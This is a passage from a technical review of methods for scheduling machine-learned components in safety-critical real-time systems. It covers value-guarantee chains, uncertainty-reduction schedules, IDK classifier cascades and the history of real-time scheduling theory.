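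Agrawal and colleagues show that the problem is NP-hard. No known algorithm solves such problems in time polynomial in the length of the input, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The proof uses a reduction, which rewrites a problem already known to be NP-hard as a scheduling problem, so that a fast method for scheduling would also solve the original problem quickly.

The known problem is the multiple-choice knapsack problem. It has several classes of items, and each item has a profit and a weight. The question is whether one can choose exactly one item from each class so that the total profit reaches p and the total weight does not exceed w.

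To rewrite the knapsack problem, the researchers turn each class into a stage and each item into an implementation. They set both v and vT to the item's profit, c to its weight, and the target V to p. Each schedule that guarantees the target within time w then corresponds to a solution to the knapsack problem, and vice versa. Since v and vT are equal, the worst-case and typical-case problems have the same answer here, so this reduction shows that both are NP-hard.

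The dynamic-programming tables avoid most of the search by storing one result for all sequences of choices that leave the same value to be obtained from the same remaining stages. If a thousand sequences leave 40 units to be obtained from the last three stages, the algorithm solves those stages once. It fills about n × V entries and compares up to m implementations for each, so its running time is proportional to n × m × V.

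This is consistent with the hardness result because the table grows with the size of V, not with its number of digits. Adding one digit to V makes the table about ten times larger. Computer scientists call such running times pseudo-polynomial. The method is fast when V is a modest whole number and slow when engineers measure value on a very fine scale.

The chains in the 2020 simulations require little computation. The ten-stage chains described below need fewer than 50,000 comparisons. The longest chain in the ECRTS experiments has 100 stages, two implementations per stage and a target of at most 400, so it needs no more than 80,000 comparisons. A designer with finer measurements could shrink the table by using a coarser unit. To keep the guarantee, the designer would round the worst-case bounds and the measured values down and the target up. A coarser unit would make this rounding rule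 out safe implementations more often.

All of this work happens before the system starts. During the run, the scheduler uses the current stage and the value still needed to look up one stored choice. This lookup takes the same short time however long the chain is. In a system with deadlines, a search between stages would use up some of the time the scheduler is meant to save.

### Simple rules as an alternative

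For designers who don't want to build the tables even in advance, Agrawal and colleagues suggest greedy rules, which choose what looks best at the current stage without considering the effect on later ones. The first rule picks the safe implementation with the largest guaranteed value, v. The second picks the one with the shortest duration, c. The third picks the one with the most typical value per unit of time, vT/c.

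In the example with a target of 10, the first rule chooses A1 and B1 and may take 80. The other two start with A2 and, after a typical result, choose B2 and finish within 30, as the optimal method does. With a target of 11, they still start with A2, but a typical run takes up to 60 instead of the optimal 50. They cannot allow for the second-stage benefit of starting with A1, whose typical value is one unit higher and would have made the much quicker B2 sufficient.

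These mistakes affect only speed, because every rule chooses from implementations that have passed the safety check. The researchers say it is easy to construct chains on which any of the rules performs arbitrarily badly. They conjecture that for a given application, where the components' numbers follow some regular pattern, at least one simple rule will usually come close to the optimum. Designers could test several rules and keep the best.

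### The simulations in the DATE paper

In the DATE paper, Agrawal and colleagues compared five strategies on artificial chains of ten stages, with five implementations per stage. They generated 100 chains by each of two methods and ran every strategy 500 times on each chain. They set targets between 10 and 90 per cent of the largest total value that the chain could guarantee.

For each implementation, the program drew a range of values between 1 and 100 and a range of durations between 1 and 1,000. It set v to the bottom of the value range and c to the top of the duration range. In each run, the program drew an actual value and duration from these ranges.

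Under the first method, values and durations were unrelated, so a quick implementation was as likely to be good as a slow one. The researchers tried both symmetric and skewed distributions. Under the second method, implementations with higher typical values tended to take longer, as one might expect if better results require more computation.

The baseline was a "naive" strategy that always runs the implementation with the largest v. It was compared with four other strategies. Two of them optimise, one for the worst case and one for the typical case. The other two follow simple rules, choosing the implementation with the shortest typical duration or the highest typical value per unit of time. All four were substantially faster than the baseline, by up to about ten times. The advantage was larger when the distributions were skewed and when value was linked to duration.

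The tenfold figure is due more to the weak baseline than to the strength of the other strategies. The naive strategy ignores time, so when better implementations take longer, it tends to pick slow ones. A competent engineer would be unlikely to use it. The shortest-duration rule came close to the optimal typical-case strategy in all the experiments without needing a table, which is a more informative result.

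### The simulations in the ECRTS paper

For the ECRTS paper, Agrawal and colleagues generated chains that resemble a choice between conventional and learned software. Every stage had one implementation of each kind, both with durations between 10 and 50. The program drew two guaranteed values between 1 and 5 and assigned the larger to the conventional implementation and the smaller to the learned one. The conventional implementation's typical value equalled its guaranteed value, while the learned implementation's was between 2 and 10 times its guaranteed value.

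With these settings, the conventional implementation's guaranteed and typical values both average 3.8. The learned implementation's guaranteed value averages 2.2, but its typical value averages about 13, so the simulated LECs typically yield more than three times as much value in the same average time.

The researchers generated 100 chains for each configuration and divided the duration of every other strategy by that of the optimal typical-case strategy, so a result of 1.50 means that a strategy took 50 per cent longer than the optimal one. The table shows some of their results and gives the target as a percentage of the largest total value that the chain can guarantee.

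| Stages and target | Optimised for the worst case | Largest guaranteed value | Shortest duration | Most typical value per unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 stages, 20% | 1.17 | 2.24 | 6.41 | 1.04 |
| 5 stages, 50% | 1.34 | 4.44 | 6.26 | 1.14 |
| 5 stages, 80% | 1.78 | 5.08 | 5.42 | 1.02 |
| 5 stages, 80% (second set of chains) | 1.53 | 4.56 | 4.89 | 1.01 |
| 100 stages, 80% | 1.51 | 5.64 | 6.49 | 1.08 |

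Across all the reported configurations, optimising for the worst case took 17 to 78 per cent more time. The researchers take this as support for optimising for typical runs while guaranteeing safety in every run. The rule based on typical value per unit of time was never more than 14 per cent slower than the optimum, and it did not get steadily worse as the chains became longer.

However, the comparison favours the typical-case strategy because every simulated execution took exactly c and yielded exactly vT. No stage fell below its typical bound, so the results leave out the slow recoveries that the strategy risks when one does. The DATE simulations were a harder test because their values varied from run to run and often fell below the typical figure.

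The results are also less precise than their two decimal places suggest. The third and fourth rows of the table come from the same configuration, which appears in both of the paper's sets of results, but the penalty for optimising for the worst case is 78 per cent in one set and 53 per cent in the other. The researchers report averages without standard deviations or confidence intervals, so much of the highest figure may be due to chance.

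### Why the two sets of simulations disagree

The two papers rank the simple rules in opposite ways. The shortest-duration rule nearly matched the optimum in the DATE simulations, but it took about five to six times as long in the ECRTS simulations. The rule based on value per unit of time was the only one that performed poorly under the second DATE method, yet it was the best simple rule in the ECRTS paper.

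The design of the chains convincingly explains the results for value per unit of time. Under the second DATE method, an implementation with twice the value took roughly twice as long, so the ratio was nearly the same for every implementation and was almost no help in choosing between them. In the ECRTS chains, value and duration were unrelated, and the learned implementations often had very high typical values, so choosing by the ratio selected implementations that were both productive and quick.

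Differences between the DATE and ECRTS runs could have made the shortest-duration rule less effective in the latter. A DATE scheduler had five implementations with widely varying durations, so choosing the quickest saved a lot of time, whereas an ECRTS scheduler had only two, with a narrower range of durations. The ECRTS runs could also stop once they reached the target, so a productive component early in the chain could make later stages unnecessary. The shortest-duration rule ignores this benefit and will often choose a conventional implementation that is slightly quicker but yields much less.

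But these differences don't seem large enough to explain the reported figures. With five stages and a target of 20 per cent, the target is never more than 5 and averages about 4. Under the stated settings, the quicker implementation passes the safety check at every stage. It also usually reaches the target at the first stage, so a run that may stop there should take little longer than the optimum. If every stage has to run, the rule takes the quickest implementation throughout, which no strategy can beat, so its score would be exactly 1. The paper reports 6.41 and adds that its broad conclusions are the same whether or not runs stop early.

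The code may have applied a different rule from the one in the text, or the figures may contain an error. Until someone repeats the experiment, the shortest-duration results are poor evidence that the rule fails on such chains. The safety proof is unaffected because it holds for any choice among safe implementations.

A designer choosing a rule would need to know how value and duration are related in the actual components. Neither paper provides such data, because all the chains were synthetic and none of the numbers came from a trained network. In the ECRTS simulations, the program assigned every learned implementation a guaranteed value of at least 1. Agrawal and colleagues called their evaluation "very preliminary" and planned a more thorough one, with distributions based on the observed characteristics of real LECs and more rigorous statistics.

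## What changes when the restrictions are lifted

In 2020 Agrawal and colleagues sketched how engineers might lift three restrictions of their model: that stages don't affect one another, that each implementation has only one way of operating, and that running times hardly vary. The safety check still works in all three cases because it depends only on guaranteed values. Finding a fast schedule can become much harder, especially when one stage affects the next.

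### Dependent stages, several modes and variable running times

When one stage affects the next, as in the researchers' people-counting example, the feasibility test still never passes an unsafe computation, but it can reject a feasible one. Suppose one classifier guarantees a value of 7 in sparse scenes and 2 in crowded ones, while another guarantees 2 and 7. Each has a worst-case value of 2, so the test uses 2 as the stage's guaranteed value, even though a scheduler that knows the count before it chooses can always obtain 7. Engineers could give each classifier a separate bound for each kind of scene, but the scheduling tables would then need separate entries too, so ten kinds of scene would make them ten times larger. The guarantee would also hold only if the count was right.

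Several modes are easier to handle. Engineers could represent an anytime planner, which keeps improving its path until stopped, as ten implementations with different stopping times. Each would have the value that the planner guarantees by its stopping time. The schedule would be safe but perhaps a little slower than the best one, because the ideal stopping time might lie between two of the ten.

Allowing running times to vary requires the least change. A typical running time replaces c in the table for typical runs. If there is a deadline, however, the safety check has to take time into account, and the problem changes much more.

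### Free order, multiplied uncertainties and a deadline

Baruah and colleagues lifted several restrictions together in their 2022 model of functional uncertainty. They consider a vehicle or robot that repeatedly checks whether its path is clear, using components that draw on cameras, laser scanners, radar or other sources. During each check, it runs the components one at a time, in any order, and each at most once.

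If a component reports a hazard, the vehicle stops as quickly as it safely can. If it reports a clear path, it also gives an uncertainty between 0 and 1, and the system multiplies this by the uncertainties from the components it has already run. The check succeeds once the product is no higher than a target, Q. If the check has not succeeded by a deadline, D, an emergency handler takes over and may stop the vehicle.

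Engineers supply three numbers for each component:

- d is its duration, which the researchers assume to be constant.
- q is a worst-case bound. The component's uncertainty is never higher than this.
- qT is a typical bound. The uncertainty is higher than this only in pathological executions.

The system must reach the target by the deadline in every run and should be as quick as possible in typical runs. If the allowed error probability is 10⁻⁹, there can be up to a one-in-a-billion chance that a path the system classifies as clear is not clear.

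The researchers illustrate the model with three components, a target of 10⁻⁹ and a deadline of 8.

| Component | Duration (d) | Worst-case uncertainty (q) | Typical uncertainty (qT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 2 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ |
| C2 | 3 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ |
| C3 | 4 | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ |

Running all three would take 9, so the system has time for only two. C2 and C3 are the only pair that guarantees the target, since 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁹. A static schedule must use that pair, which takes 7 even in typical runs.

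An adaptive schedule starts with C3. In a typical run, C3's uncertainty is at most 10⁻⁶, so C1's guarantee of 10⁻³ is enough to reach the target, and the system finishes at 6. If C3's uncertainty is higher than 10⁻⁶, the system runs C2 instead of C1 and finishes at 7, which still meets the deadline.

The gap between static and adaptive schedules can be much larger. Suppose the deadline is 100 and the target is 10⁻⁶. A slow component takes 99 and guarantees 10⁻⁴. Two quick components each take 1, guarantee 10⁻² and typically achieve 10⁻⁴. Together, the quick components guarantee only 10⁻⁴, so a static schedule needs the slow component and one quick one, and takes 100.

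An adaptive schedule runs a quick component first. If this achieves 10⁻⁴, the second quick component is enough, and the check takes 2 units of time. If not, 99 units remain for the slow component. In the first case, a static schedule takes 50 times as long as the adaptive one. This ratio grows without limit as the deadline lengthens and the slow component becomes correspondingly slower, so Baruah and colleagues conclude that static schedules can be arbitrarily worse.

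The adaptive schedule is better in both examples only because there isn't time to run every component. If the deadline in the first example were 101, a static schedule could run both quick components first and the slow one last. It would typically stop after 2, just as the adaptive schedule does. With a deadline of 9 in the three-component example, a static order of C1, C2, C3 would typically finish at 5.

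### Why checking feasibility becomes hard

In the 2020 model, engineers check feasibility by adding up the strongest bound at each stage. With a deadline D, the strongest component may not be the best choice, because it may leave no time for two others that would do better together. Engineers have to find the best set of components that fits within D, which is a form of the knapsack problem. Baruah and colleagues state that even deciding whether any schedule can guarantee the target is NP-hard.

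The difficulty comes from the deadline, not from multiplication or the free order. Without a deadline, the system could run every component and multiply the results. Feasibility would be just as hard to check in the 2020 chain if it had a deadline, because the knapsack proof for that model concerns whether a schedule can guarantee the target within a given time.

To identify safe choices in the 2022 model, the researchers calculate M(S, d), the lowest uncertainty that a set S of unused components can guarantee within time d:

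M(S, d) = minimum, over the components i in S that fit within d, of qᵢ × M(S without i, d − dᵢ).

If no component fits, M is 1. When the system still needs to reduce the uncertainty by a factor of r, component i is a safe choice if

M(S without i, d − dᵢ) ≤ r ÷ qᵢ.

This is the 2020 safety check with division in place of subtraction and a time limit added. In the example, it rejects C1 as the first component because the system would then have 6 units of time left and might still need a factor of 10⁻⁶. Running both C2 and C3 would take 7 units, and C3 alone guarantees only 10⁻⁵. C2 and C3 each pass the check as the first component.

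The table for M has an entry for every set of components and every duration up to D, so the time to build it is proportional to 2ⁿ × D for n components. Three components have 8 subsets, and 20 have more than a million. An engineer who only needs to check whether a target is feasible can use the standard knapsack method, which takes about n × D steps if durations are whole numbers. The scheduler needs the larger table because it must account for what every possible set of remaining components can guarantee.

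To keep decisions quick during the run, the researchers use a semi-adaptive schedule, with typical and emergency sequences prepared in advance, as in the semi-static version of the 2020 model. In the example, the typical sequence is C3 followed by C1, and C2 is the emergency sequence after C3. The algorithm finds the best semi-adaptive schedule. A fully adaptive scheduler could also revise its plan after an unusually good result, but the researchers feared it might take too long during the run and left it to future work.

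They tested the algorithm on random sets of 3 to 20 components, with 250 sets of each size. Preparing the schedules on a server processor took about 15 minutes for 20 components and less than a second for up to 10, the most they expect a vehicle to use. They write that a laptop can comfortably handle 30 or so. But if each extra component doubles the time, 30 components would take more than ten days, so this remark may apply only to the table for M.

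In typical runs, the semi-adaptive schedule took less than half as long as the best static one for most sizes. It did at least as well as the static schedule as long as components returned their worst-case uncertainty with a probability below 0.45, and by definition such results should be far rarer than that. The researchers always set the target to the lowest uncertainty the components could guarantee by the deadline, so the results don't show how much a semi-adaptive schedule gains when the target is easier to reach. All the components were synthetic, as in 2020.

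### What multiplication assumes

If two detectors wrongly report a clear path with probabilities of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵, the probability that both are wrong is 10⁻⁹ only if their errors are independent. Baruah and colleagues assume independence to justify multiplying the probabilities, but they don't test that assumption.

Suppose that both detectors miss a particular kind of obstacle, perhaps because neither had seen one in training, and that they meet it in one check in a million. Both are then wrong with a probability of at least 10⁻⁶, which is 1,000 times the target. Their separate figures of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵ can still be perfectly accurate, since each can include the shared one in a million. If all their other errors are independent, the joint probability is about

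10⁻⁶ + (9.9 × 10⁻⁵) × (9 × 10⁻⁶) ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶.

Nearly all of this comes from the shared cause. A third detector with the same weakness would make the calculated product smaller, but the true probability could not fall below 10⁻⁶. Multiplying the separate figures therefore cannot justify a target of 10⁻⁹ here.

The model lets each component adjust its uncertainty to current conditions, so the detectors could in principle report high uncertainty whenever they met such an obstacle. But the worst-case bound q has to cover those conditions too, which would push it close to 1 for both detectors, and the target would no longer be feasible.

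The researchers note that their algorithm also works with some other ways of combining uncertainties, including addition. Using one of these instead of multiplication doesn't solve the problem, because the effect of a shared cause depends on which components the system combines, and the components' separate figures don't include that information. To justify 10⁻⁹, engineers would have to show that the causes the detectors share have a total probability below 10⁻⁹. That could be as hard as showing that a single detector has an error rate of 10⁻⁹, which multiplication was supposed to make unnecessary.

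### Cascades of classifiers that can answer "I don't know"

Another way to use several components is to run them in sequence until one is confident enough. An IDK cascade does this with IDK classifiers, which are ordinary classifiers that output "I don't know" (IDK) when their confidence is below a threshold. A small, fast network can classify the easy images, so the system runs large, slow ones only on the difficult images.

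In *Optimal Synthesis of IDK-Cascades*, Baruah, Burns and Wu (2021) worked out which classifiers to include in a cascade and in what order. They describe each classifier by its WCET, d, and the probability p that it gives a real answer. The last classifier must always answer. It could be a human expert or, in some applications, a very large network.

In their example, the final classifier F takes 10, and three IDK classifiers are available.

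| Classifier | Duration (d) | Probability of an answer (p) | d/p |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | 5 | 0.60 | 8.33 |
| K2 | 3 | 0.20 | 15 |
| K3 | 6 | 0.75 | 8 |
| F | 10 | 1.00 | 10 |

F alone always takes 10. If K1 runs first, F is needed in only 40 per cent of cases, and the average falls to 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 9. But when K1 fails to answer, the total is 15, so the cascade is faster on average and slower in the worst case.

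When the classifiers succeed independently of one another, sorting them by d/p, smallest first, gives the order with the lowest average time. For two neighbouring classifiers i and j, running i first takes dᵢ + (1 − pᵢ)dⱼ on average, and running j first takes dⱼ + (1 − pⱼ)dᵢ. The first is smaller when dᵢ/pᵢ < dⱼ/pⱼ. Engineers can leave out any classifiers that come after F, which gives K3, K1, F, with an average of 8.25. Sorting takes about n log n steps, so it is fast even for a long list.

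This cascade's longest run takes 21, so a deadline shorter than that rules it out. The best choice among the same four classifiers depends on the deadline.

| Deadline | Best cascade | Average duration | Longest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 14 | F | 10 | 10 |
| 15 | K1, F | 9 | 15 |
| 16 to 20 | K3, F | 8.5 | 16 |
| 21 or more | K3, K1, F | 8.25 | 21 |

The researchers find the best cascade for a given deadline with a table of n × D entries. They suspect this problem is NP-hard but have not proved it. A simpler method goes down the sorted list and includes every classifier that leaves enough time for F. It always meets the deadline, but its average can be arbitrarily worse than the optimum.

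If engineers overestimate p, the cascade will be slower on average than they expect, but if they underestimate d, it may miss a deadline. Baruah and colleagues therefore treat d, but not p, as critical to safety when there is a deadline.

Neither number measures how often the answers are right. An IDK classifier "succeeds" whenever it gives an answer other than "I don't know," even a wrong one, and the researchers assume that answers above the threshold are accurate. An IDK cascade can thus guarantee an answer by a deadline, but it has no equivalent of the 2020 guarantee that every run's value reaches a target.

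### Classifiers that fail on the same inputs

The sorting rule fails when the same inputs are difficult for different classifiers. *Optimally ordering IDK classifiers subject to deadlines* (Baruah, Burns and colleagues, 2022) considers the extreme case, in which a weaker classifier classifies only inputs that a stronger one could also classify. This may be roughly true of two networks that process the same image at low and high resolution.

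In one of their examples, a small network takes 5 and answers half of all inputs, a medium network takes 9 and answers 80 per cent, and a final classifier takes 15. If the networks were independent, running all three in order would be best, with an average of

5 + 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 15 = 11.

But if the medium network can handle every input the small one can, running the small one first doesn't reduce the share of inputs that reach the final classifier, which stays at 20 per cent. The average is then 5 + 0.5 × 9 + 0.2 × 15 = 12.5. Leaving out the small network is better because it lowers the average to 12.

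In a fully dependent group like this, the classifiers should run from weakest to strongest, and an algorithm can find which of the n classifiers to include in about n² steps. Several independent groups of this kind are harder to combine, because the best cascade for one group can change when another is available. If the system in the example also has an unrelated classifier that takes 8 and answers 75 per cent of inputs, the small network becomes worth running again. A cascade of the small network, the unrelated classifier and the final one takes 10.875 on average, the lowest possible. The algorithm for combining groups tries every subset of classifiers, so its running time grows exponentially with their number.

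Real classifiers are often somewhere between independent and fully dependent. In *Scheduling IDK classifiers with arbitrary dependences to minimize the expected time*, Abdelzaher, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) measured the dependence by running all the classifiers on the same inputs and counting how often each combination of them answered. With n classifiers there are 2ⁿ combinations, and they recommend at least 100 × 2ⁿ inputs.

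In the first case study, the researchers tested four versions of the image-recognition network ResNet, with between 18 and 152 layers, on 50,000 photographs from ImageNet. The second used 1,800 samples from recordings of three ground vehicles at a US Army research site. One of its four classifiers used a microphone array, one a seismic sensor, one both, and one a camera. In both studies, the researchers set the confidence thresholds so that at least 95 per cent of the answers a classifier gave were correct.

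The table shows how often all four classifiers answered IDK, along with what the researchers calculated for independent and fully dependent classifiers.

| Case study | If independent | Measured | If fully dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four ResNet networks | 5.4% | 31.8% | 41.0% |
| Vehicle recognition | 1.3% | 3.1% | 9.3% |

The four ResNet networks all failed to answer on the same photograph almost six times as often as multiplying their individual failure rates predicts. They have similar designs and receive the same photographs, so it isn't surprising that many of the same ones are difficult for all of them.

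In the vehicle study, the figure was 2.3 times the prediction. The published counts indicate that the prediction was too low because some of the classifiers shared a sensor. The seismic classifier and the one that combined seismic and acoustic data both answered IDK on the same 5.8 per cent of samples, whereas multiplying their separate IDK rates predicts 2.4 per cent. Multiplication was accurate for the seismic and camera classifiers, which used different sensors. They both answered IDK on the same 18.3 per cent of samples, compared with a prediction of 18.5 per cent.

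This supports using different sensors, but it cannot establish the degree of independence that the 2022 model requires. The researchers counted missing answers, not wrong ones, and a cause of failure that occurs once in a million inputs would probably not appear in 1,800 samples. The ResNet result is more damaging to the independence assumption, because it shows that multiplying probabilities gives badly wrong results even for events common enough to count.

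Dependence also affects the average duration. For the ResNet study, the researchers added a hypothetical final classifier that takes 1,000 milliseconds. An engineer who assumed independence would choose a cascade with a predicted average of 111 milliseconds, but its actual average, calculated from the measured combinations, is 405.44 milliseconds. The best cascade is hardly faster, at 405.39, so assuming independence leads to a nearly optimal order but a very optimistic forecast. In the vehicle study, it leads to the best order, but the predicted average is 110.2 milliseconds and the actual one is 242.5.

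If no final classifier is available, engineers can instead set a minimum for the share of inputs that the cascade answers. With a minimum of 95 per cent, the best cascade uses three of the nine available vehicle classifiers and takes 10.9 milliseconds on average. Abdelzaher and colleagues explain that at least 90 per cent of all inputs then receive a correct answer, about 5 per cent a wrong one, and about 5 per cent none. These are averages over many inputs, so they don't limit how often the cascade is wrong in an unusual environment.

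The method can enforce a deadline, but the case studies do not show it enforcing a hard one. Instead of worst-case execution times, the researchers used running times that each classifier exceeded in 5 per cent of executions. They say that engineers who need high reliability could use higher values.

When the researchers tested four of the ResNet cascades on 10,000 new images, average durations were 2 to 3 per cent lower than predicted and the share of inputs answered was about 3 per cent lower. The new images were the same kind of photograph as the earlier ones, so this was a fairly mild test of whether the measured dependence holds on other data.

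Finding the best cascade of n classifiers takes a number of steps proportional to 4ⁿ. For 20 classifiers, the search took less than 20 minutes on one core of a laptop. Abdelzaher and colleagues also extended the method to several processors that run classifiers in parallel, which makes the scheduling problem NP-complete. The cascades treat every input separately, so recognising a vehicle in one camera frame doesn't help a cascade recognise the same vehicle in the next.

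### When the estimated probabilities are wrong

A classifier may answer less often in service than in testing, for example because of different weather. Baruah, Burns and Davis (2023), in *Optimal Synthesis of Robust IDK Classifier Cascades*, limit how much this difference can slow a cascade. They compare the cascade's true average duration with that of the best cascade an engineer could have chosen under the same deadline, knowing exactly how likely the classifiers were to answer. The designer sets the largest acceptable ratio between the two.

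In the example, two IDK classifiers have durations of 5 and 8, and the final classifier has a duration of 20. The table lists each cascade as the durations of its classifiers, in order.

| Cascade | Longest run | Limit on the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 8, 20 | 33 | 1.65 |
| 8, 5, 20 | 33 | 2.6 |
| 5, 20 | 25 | 3.125 |
| 20 | 20 | 4 |
| 8, 20 | 28 | 5.6 |

Running only the final classifier doesn't rely on any estimate, but it takes four times as long as necessary if the classifier that takes 5 would always have answered. The first cascade does worst when neither IDK classifier ever answers. The system then takes 33 when it could have taken 20, a ratio of 1.65.

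The algorithm removes every cascade that exceeds the deadline or the chosen ratio, then picks the remaining one with the lowest average running time under the estimated probabilities. That cascade will be fast if the estimates are right, and the ratio limits how much time is lost if they are wrong.

This protection may require a longer deadline. If the ratio can be at most 3, only the first two cascades qualify, and both need a deadline of at least 33. The designer has to accept a ratio of at least 3.125 to meet a deadline of 25.

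The limit on the ratio holds however wrong the probabilities are, but it applies to an average, so individual runs can exceed it. The deadline applies to every run because it depends only on the durations, which Baruah and colleagues assume are constant. They also assume that engineers have set the confidence thresholds high enough to keep wrong answers acceptably rare, so their method provides no protection if wrong answers become more common.

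### Results and costs by restriction

| Restriction lifted | Result | Cost | Type of guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stages don't affect one another | The 2020 safety check still works | It may reject feasible computations, and avoiding this needs larger tables | Worst-case value |
| One mode per implementation | Each mode becomes an implementation | A continuous range of modes is only approximate | Worst-case value |
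| Nearly constant running times | The 2020 safety check is unchanged | One more number for each implementation | Worst-case value, typical duration |
| Fixed order, added values and no deadline | The system reaches a target uncertainty by a deadline | Feasibility is NP-hard, tables take 2ⁿ × D steps, and errors must be independent | Worst-case uncertainty and deadline, typical duration |
| Every stage must run (independent IDK cascades) | Sorting by d/p gives the lowest average | n log n steps, or n × D with a deadline, and no guaranteed value | Expected duration, worst-case deadline |
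| Independent classifiers in a cascade | The best cascade for any dependence | 2ⁿ measured probabilities and 4ⁿ steps | Expected duration and share answered, worst-case deadline if the WCETs are sound |
| Accurate probabilities in a cascade | The average stays within a chosen ratio of the best possible | Fewer cascades qualify, and some need a longer deadline | Limit on expected duration, worst-case deadline |

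## The argument for starting with a restricted model

Agrawal and colleagues call the analysis of their model "a necessary first step", but they never set out the argument for this in one place. The table presents the argument, drawn from remarks in the two 2020 papers, with the missing steps added.

| Step in the argument | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Engineers must verify a safety-critical system before they deploy it | Both papers |
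| To verify it, they need a description that they can analyse | Both papers, for one kind of description: worst-case bounds |
| Finding the fastest safe schedule is hard even in the simple case | Proved in the ECRTS paper |
| Richer cases will be no easier | Added here |
| Results for the simple case will carry over to richer ones | Both papers, as an expectation |
| Researchers must therefore analyse the simple case first | Both papers state the conclusion but not the reasoning |

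### From verification to worst-case bounds

Agrawal and colleagues say that safety engineers need worst-case bounds to verify a system before deployment. This is correct if the guarantee has to cover every run.

Real-time systems research has long worked to the standard that a system must always respond in time. *Scheduling Algorithms for Multiprogramming in a Hard-Real-Time Environment* (Liu and Layland, 1973) separated "hard" real-time systems, which must meet this standard, from "soft" ones, for which a statistical distribution of response times is acceptable. But *A Review of Fixed Priority and EDF Scheduling* (Davis, 2013) notes that even for hard systems, engineers in practice often need only an assurance that missed deadlines are very improbable.

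The same could be true of value. If a system is safe when its risk is tolerably low, a small enough probability of missing the target value might be acceptable. The 2022 model of functional uncertainty already uses a probability of this kind as a target, such as 10⁻⁹. So verification requires a description that engineers can analyse, but it could be a probability distribution. The demand for worst-case bounds comes from defining a correct system as one that reaches its target in every run.

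### What the hardness result supports

If finding the fastest schedule is hard for a fixed chain, it is at least as hard in any model that includes the chain as a special case, because a fast method for the richer model would also solve the chain. However, some models of learned components don't include the chain, and their problems can be easier. For example, engineers can put independent IDK classifiers in the best order by sorting them.

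The hardness result also applies to finding fast schedules, whereas checking safety is quick unless the chain has a deadline. Computational difficulty is therefore a good reason to start with a restricted model for finding fast schedules, but a much weaker one for establishing safety.

### How scheduling theory grew from a simple model

The last part of the argument is the expectation that results for the simple case will carry over. Agrawal and colleagues support this by sketching possible extensions, but the history of their field is better evidence.

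Abdelzaher, Baruah and colleagues, in *Research Challenges for Combined Autonomy, AI, and Real-Time Assurance*, recall that scheduling theory began with relatively simple systems in reasonably predictable environments, and that researchers later extended it to more complex ones. Liu and Layland's paper is the classic example of the early work. They studied a single processor shared by several control tasks, such as pointing an antenna at a spacecraft, and made five assumptions:

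- Requests for each task arrive at a constant interval, called its period.
- Each task must finish before its next request arrives.
- Tasks do not depend on one another.
- Each task always takes the same time to run.
- Any other work, such as recovering from a failure, has no hard deadline.

A task's period, T, and running time, C, then describe it completely. C/T is the share of the processor's time that the task needs, and the sum of these shares over all tasks is the total utilisation, U.

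Liu and Layland proved that if the processor always runs the task with the earliest deadline, every task finishes in time as long as U is no more than 1. Many systems instead give each task a fixed priority. The best rule is then to give tasks with shorter periods higher priority, and k tasks are certain to meet their deadlines if

U ≤ k × (2^(1/k) − 1).

This limit is 0.83 for two tasks and 0.78 for three, and it approaches 0.69 as the number of tasks grows.

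In one of their examples, three tasks have periods of 3, 4 and 5, and the first two each run for 1 unit of time. With fixed priorities, the third task can run for at most 1 unit, so the processor is busy 78.3 per cent of the time. If the task with the earliest deadline always runs first, the third task can run for 2.08 units and the processor is never idle.

The 2020 model has a similar form. In both cases, engineers describe each component with a few numbers, add them up before the system runs, and compare the total with a limit.

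Davis describes how researchers lifted many of the 1973 restrictions, mainly in the 1980s and early 1990s.

| Change to the model | Effect on earlier results |
|---|---|
| Deadlines can be shorter than periods (1982) | The best fixed priorities follow deadlines instead of periods |
| Deadlines can also be longer than periods (1990) | Priorities based on deadlines are no longer always best, but a search using at most k(k + 1)/2 tests finds priorities that work, if any exist |
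| Tasks can share data (1990 and 1991) | With simple locks, an urgent task could wait indefinitely behind less urgent ones, so researchers devised locking rules that limit the wait |
| Tasks cannot be interrupted (1990s) | Running the earliest deadline first is no longer always best, because the processor may have to stay idle for an urgent task that has not yet arrived |

An example shows why the priority rule had to change. Suppose task A has a period and a deadline of 10 and runs for 4, while task B has a period of 20 and a deadline of 5 and runs for 3. If both arrive together, giving priority to the shorter period runs A first, so B finishes at 7 and misses its deadline. Giving priority to the shorter deadline runs B first, so B finishes at 3 and A at 7, both in time.

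The approach to analysis lasted better than the scheduling rules. Researchers still described each task with a few bounds and checked its deadline in the worst case. Much of Liu and Layland's analysis remained valid when periods and running times varied, though they had feared that none of it would. Minimum intervals replaced constant periods, and WCETs replaced constant running times. When tasks are independent and the processor can interrupt them, a task that arrives late or finishes early only leaves more time for the others.

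Judging by this history, many of the optimal algorithms in the 2020 papers won't be optimal in more general models. That is a reasonable objection to the papers, but the safety check is separate from the search for the fastest schedule. A system that used an outdated scheduling rule would therefore take longer but still be safe, provided it had no deadline.

A more serious difference between 1973 and 2020 is that nobody in 2020 knew how to obtain the new model's most important input, the guaranteed minimum value of a learned component, even though the model is as simple as the 1973 one. Engineers in 1973 could measure a running time with a clock, and Liu and Layland could argue that the computers of the day made it nearly constant. Scheduling theory is also only one example, and people remember it because it succeeded.

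### Restricting the system as well as the description

Liu and Layland admitted that constant periods and running times were perhaps the "least defensible" of their assumptions, but thought these properties valuable enough to be a design goal for any task that needs guaranteed service. If an engineer cannot show that a task is periodic, they can design it to be periodic, for example by reading a sensor every 10 milliseconds instead of whenever its signal changes.

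The Ravenscar profile applies this idea to a programming language. Ada, which engineers use in aircraft, railways and spacecraft, lets a program carry out several tasks at once. In full Ada, a task can create new tasks while it runs, change its priority, abort another task, or wait for whichever of several events happens first. Each of these features gives engineers more situations to consider when they analyse timing. In 1997, participants in a workshop at Ravenscar, Yorkshire, defined a subset of Ada's tasking features that leaves these out. Burns, one of the researchers behind the 2020 papers, was among its main developers, and the subset became part of the Ada 2005 standard.

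A Ravenscar program has a fixed set of tasks that exist from the start and never end. Each task's priority is fixed, except that it can rise while the task is using shared data. Tasks communicate through protected objects. Only one task at a time can change a protected object, and at most one can wait at each object. A programmer switches on the restrictions with a single line of code. The compiler then rejects most violations, and the program detects the rest as it runs.

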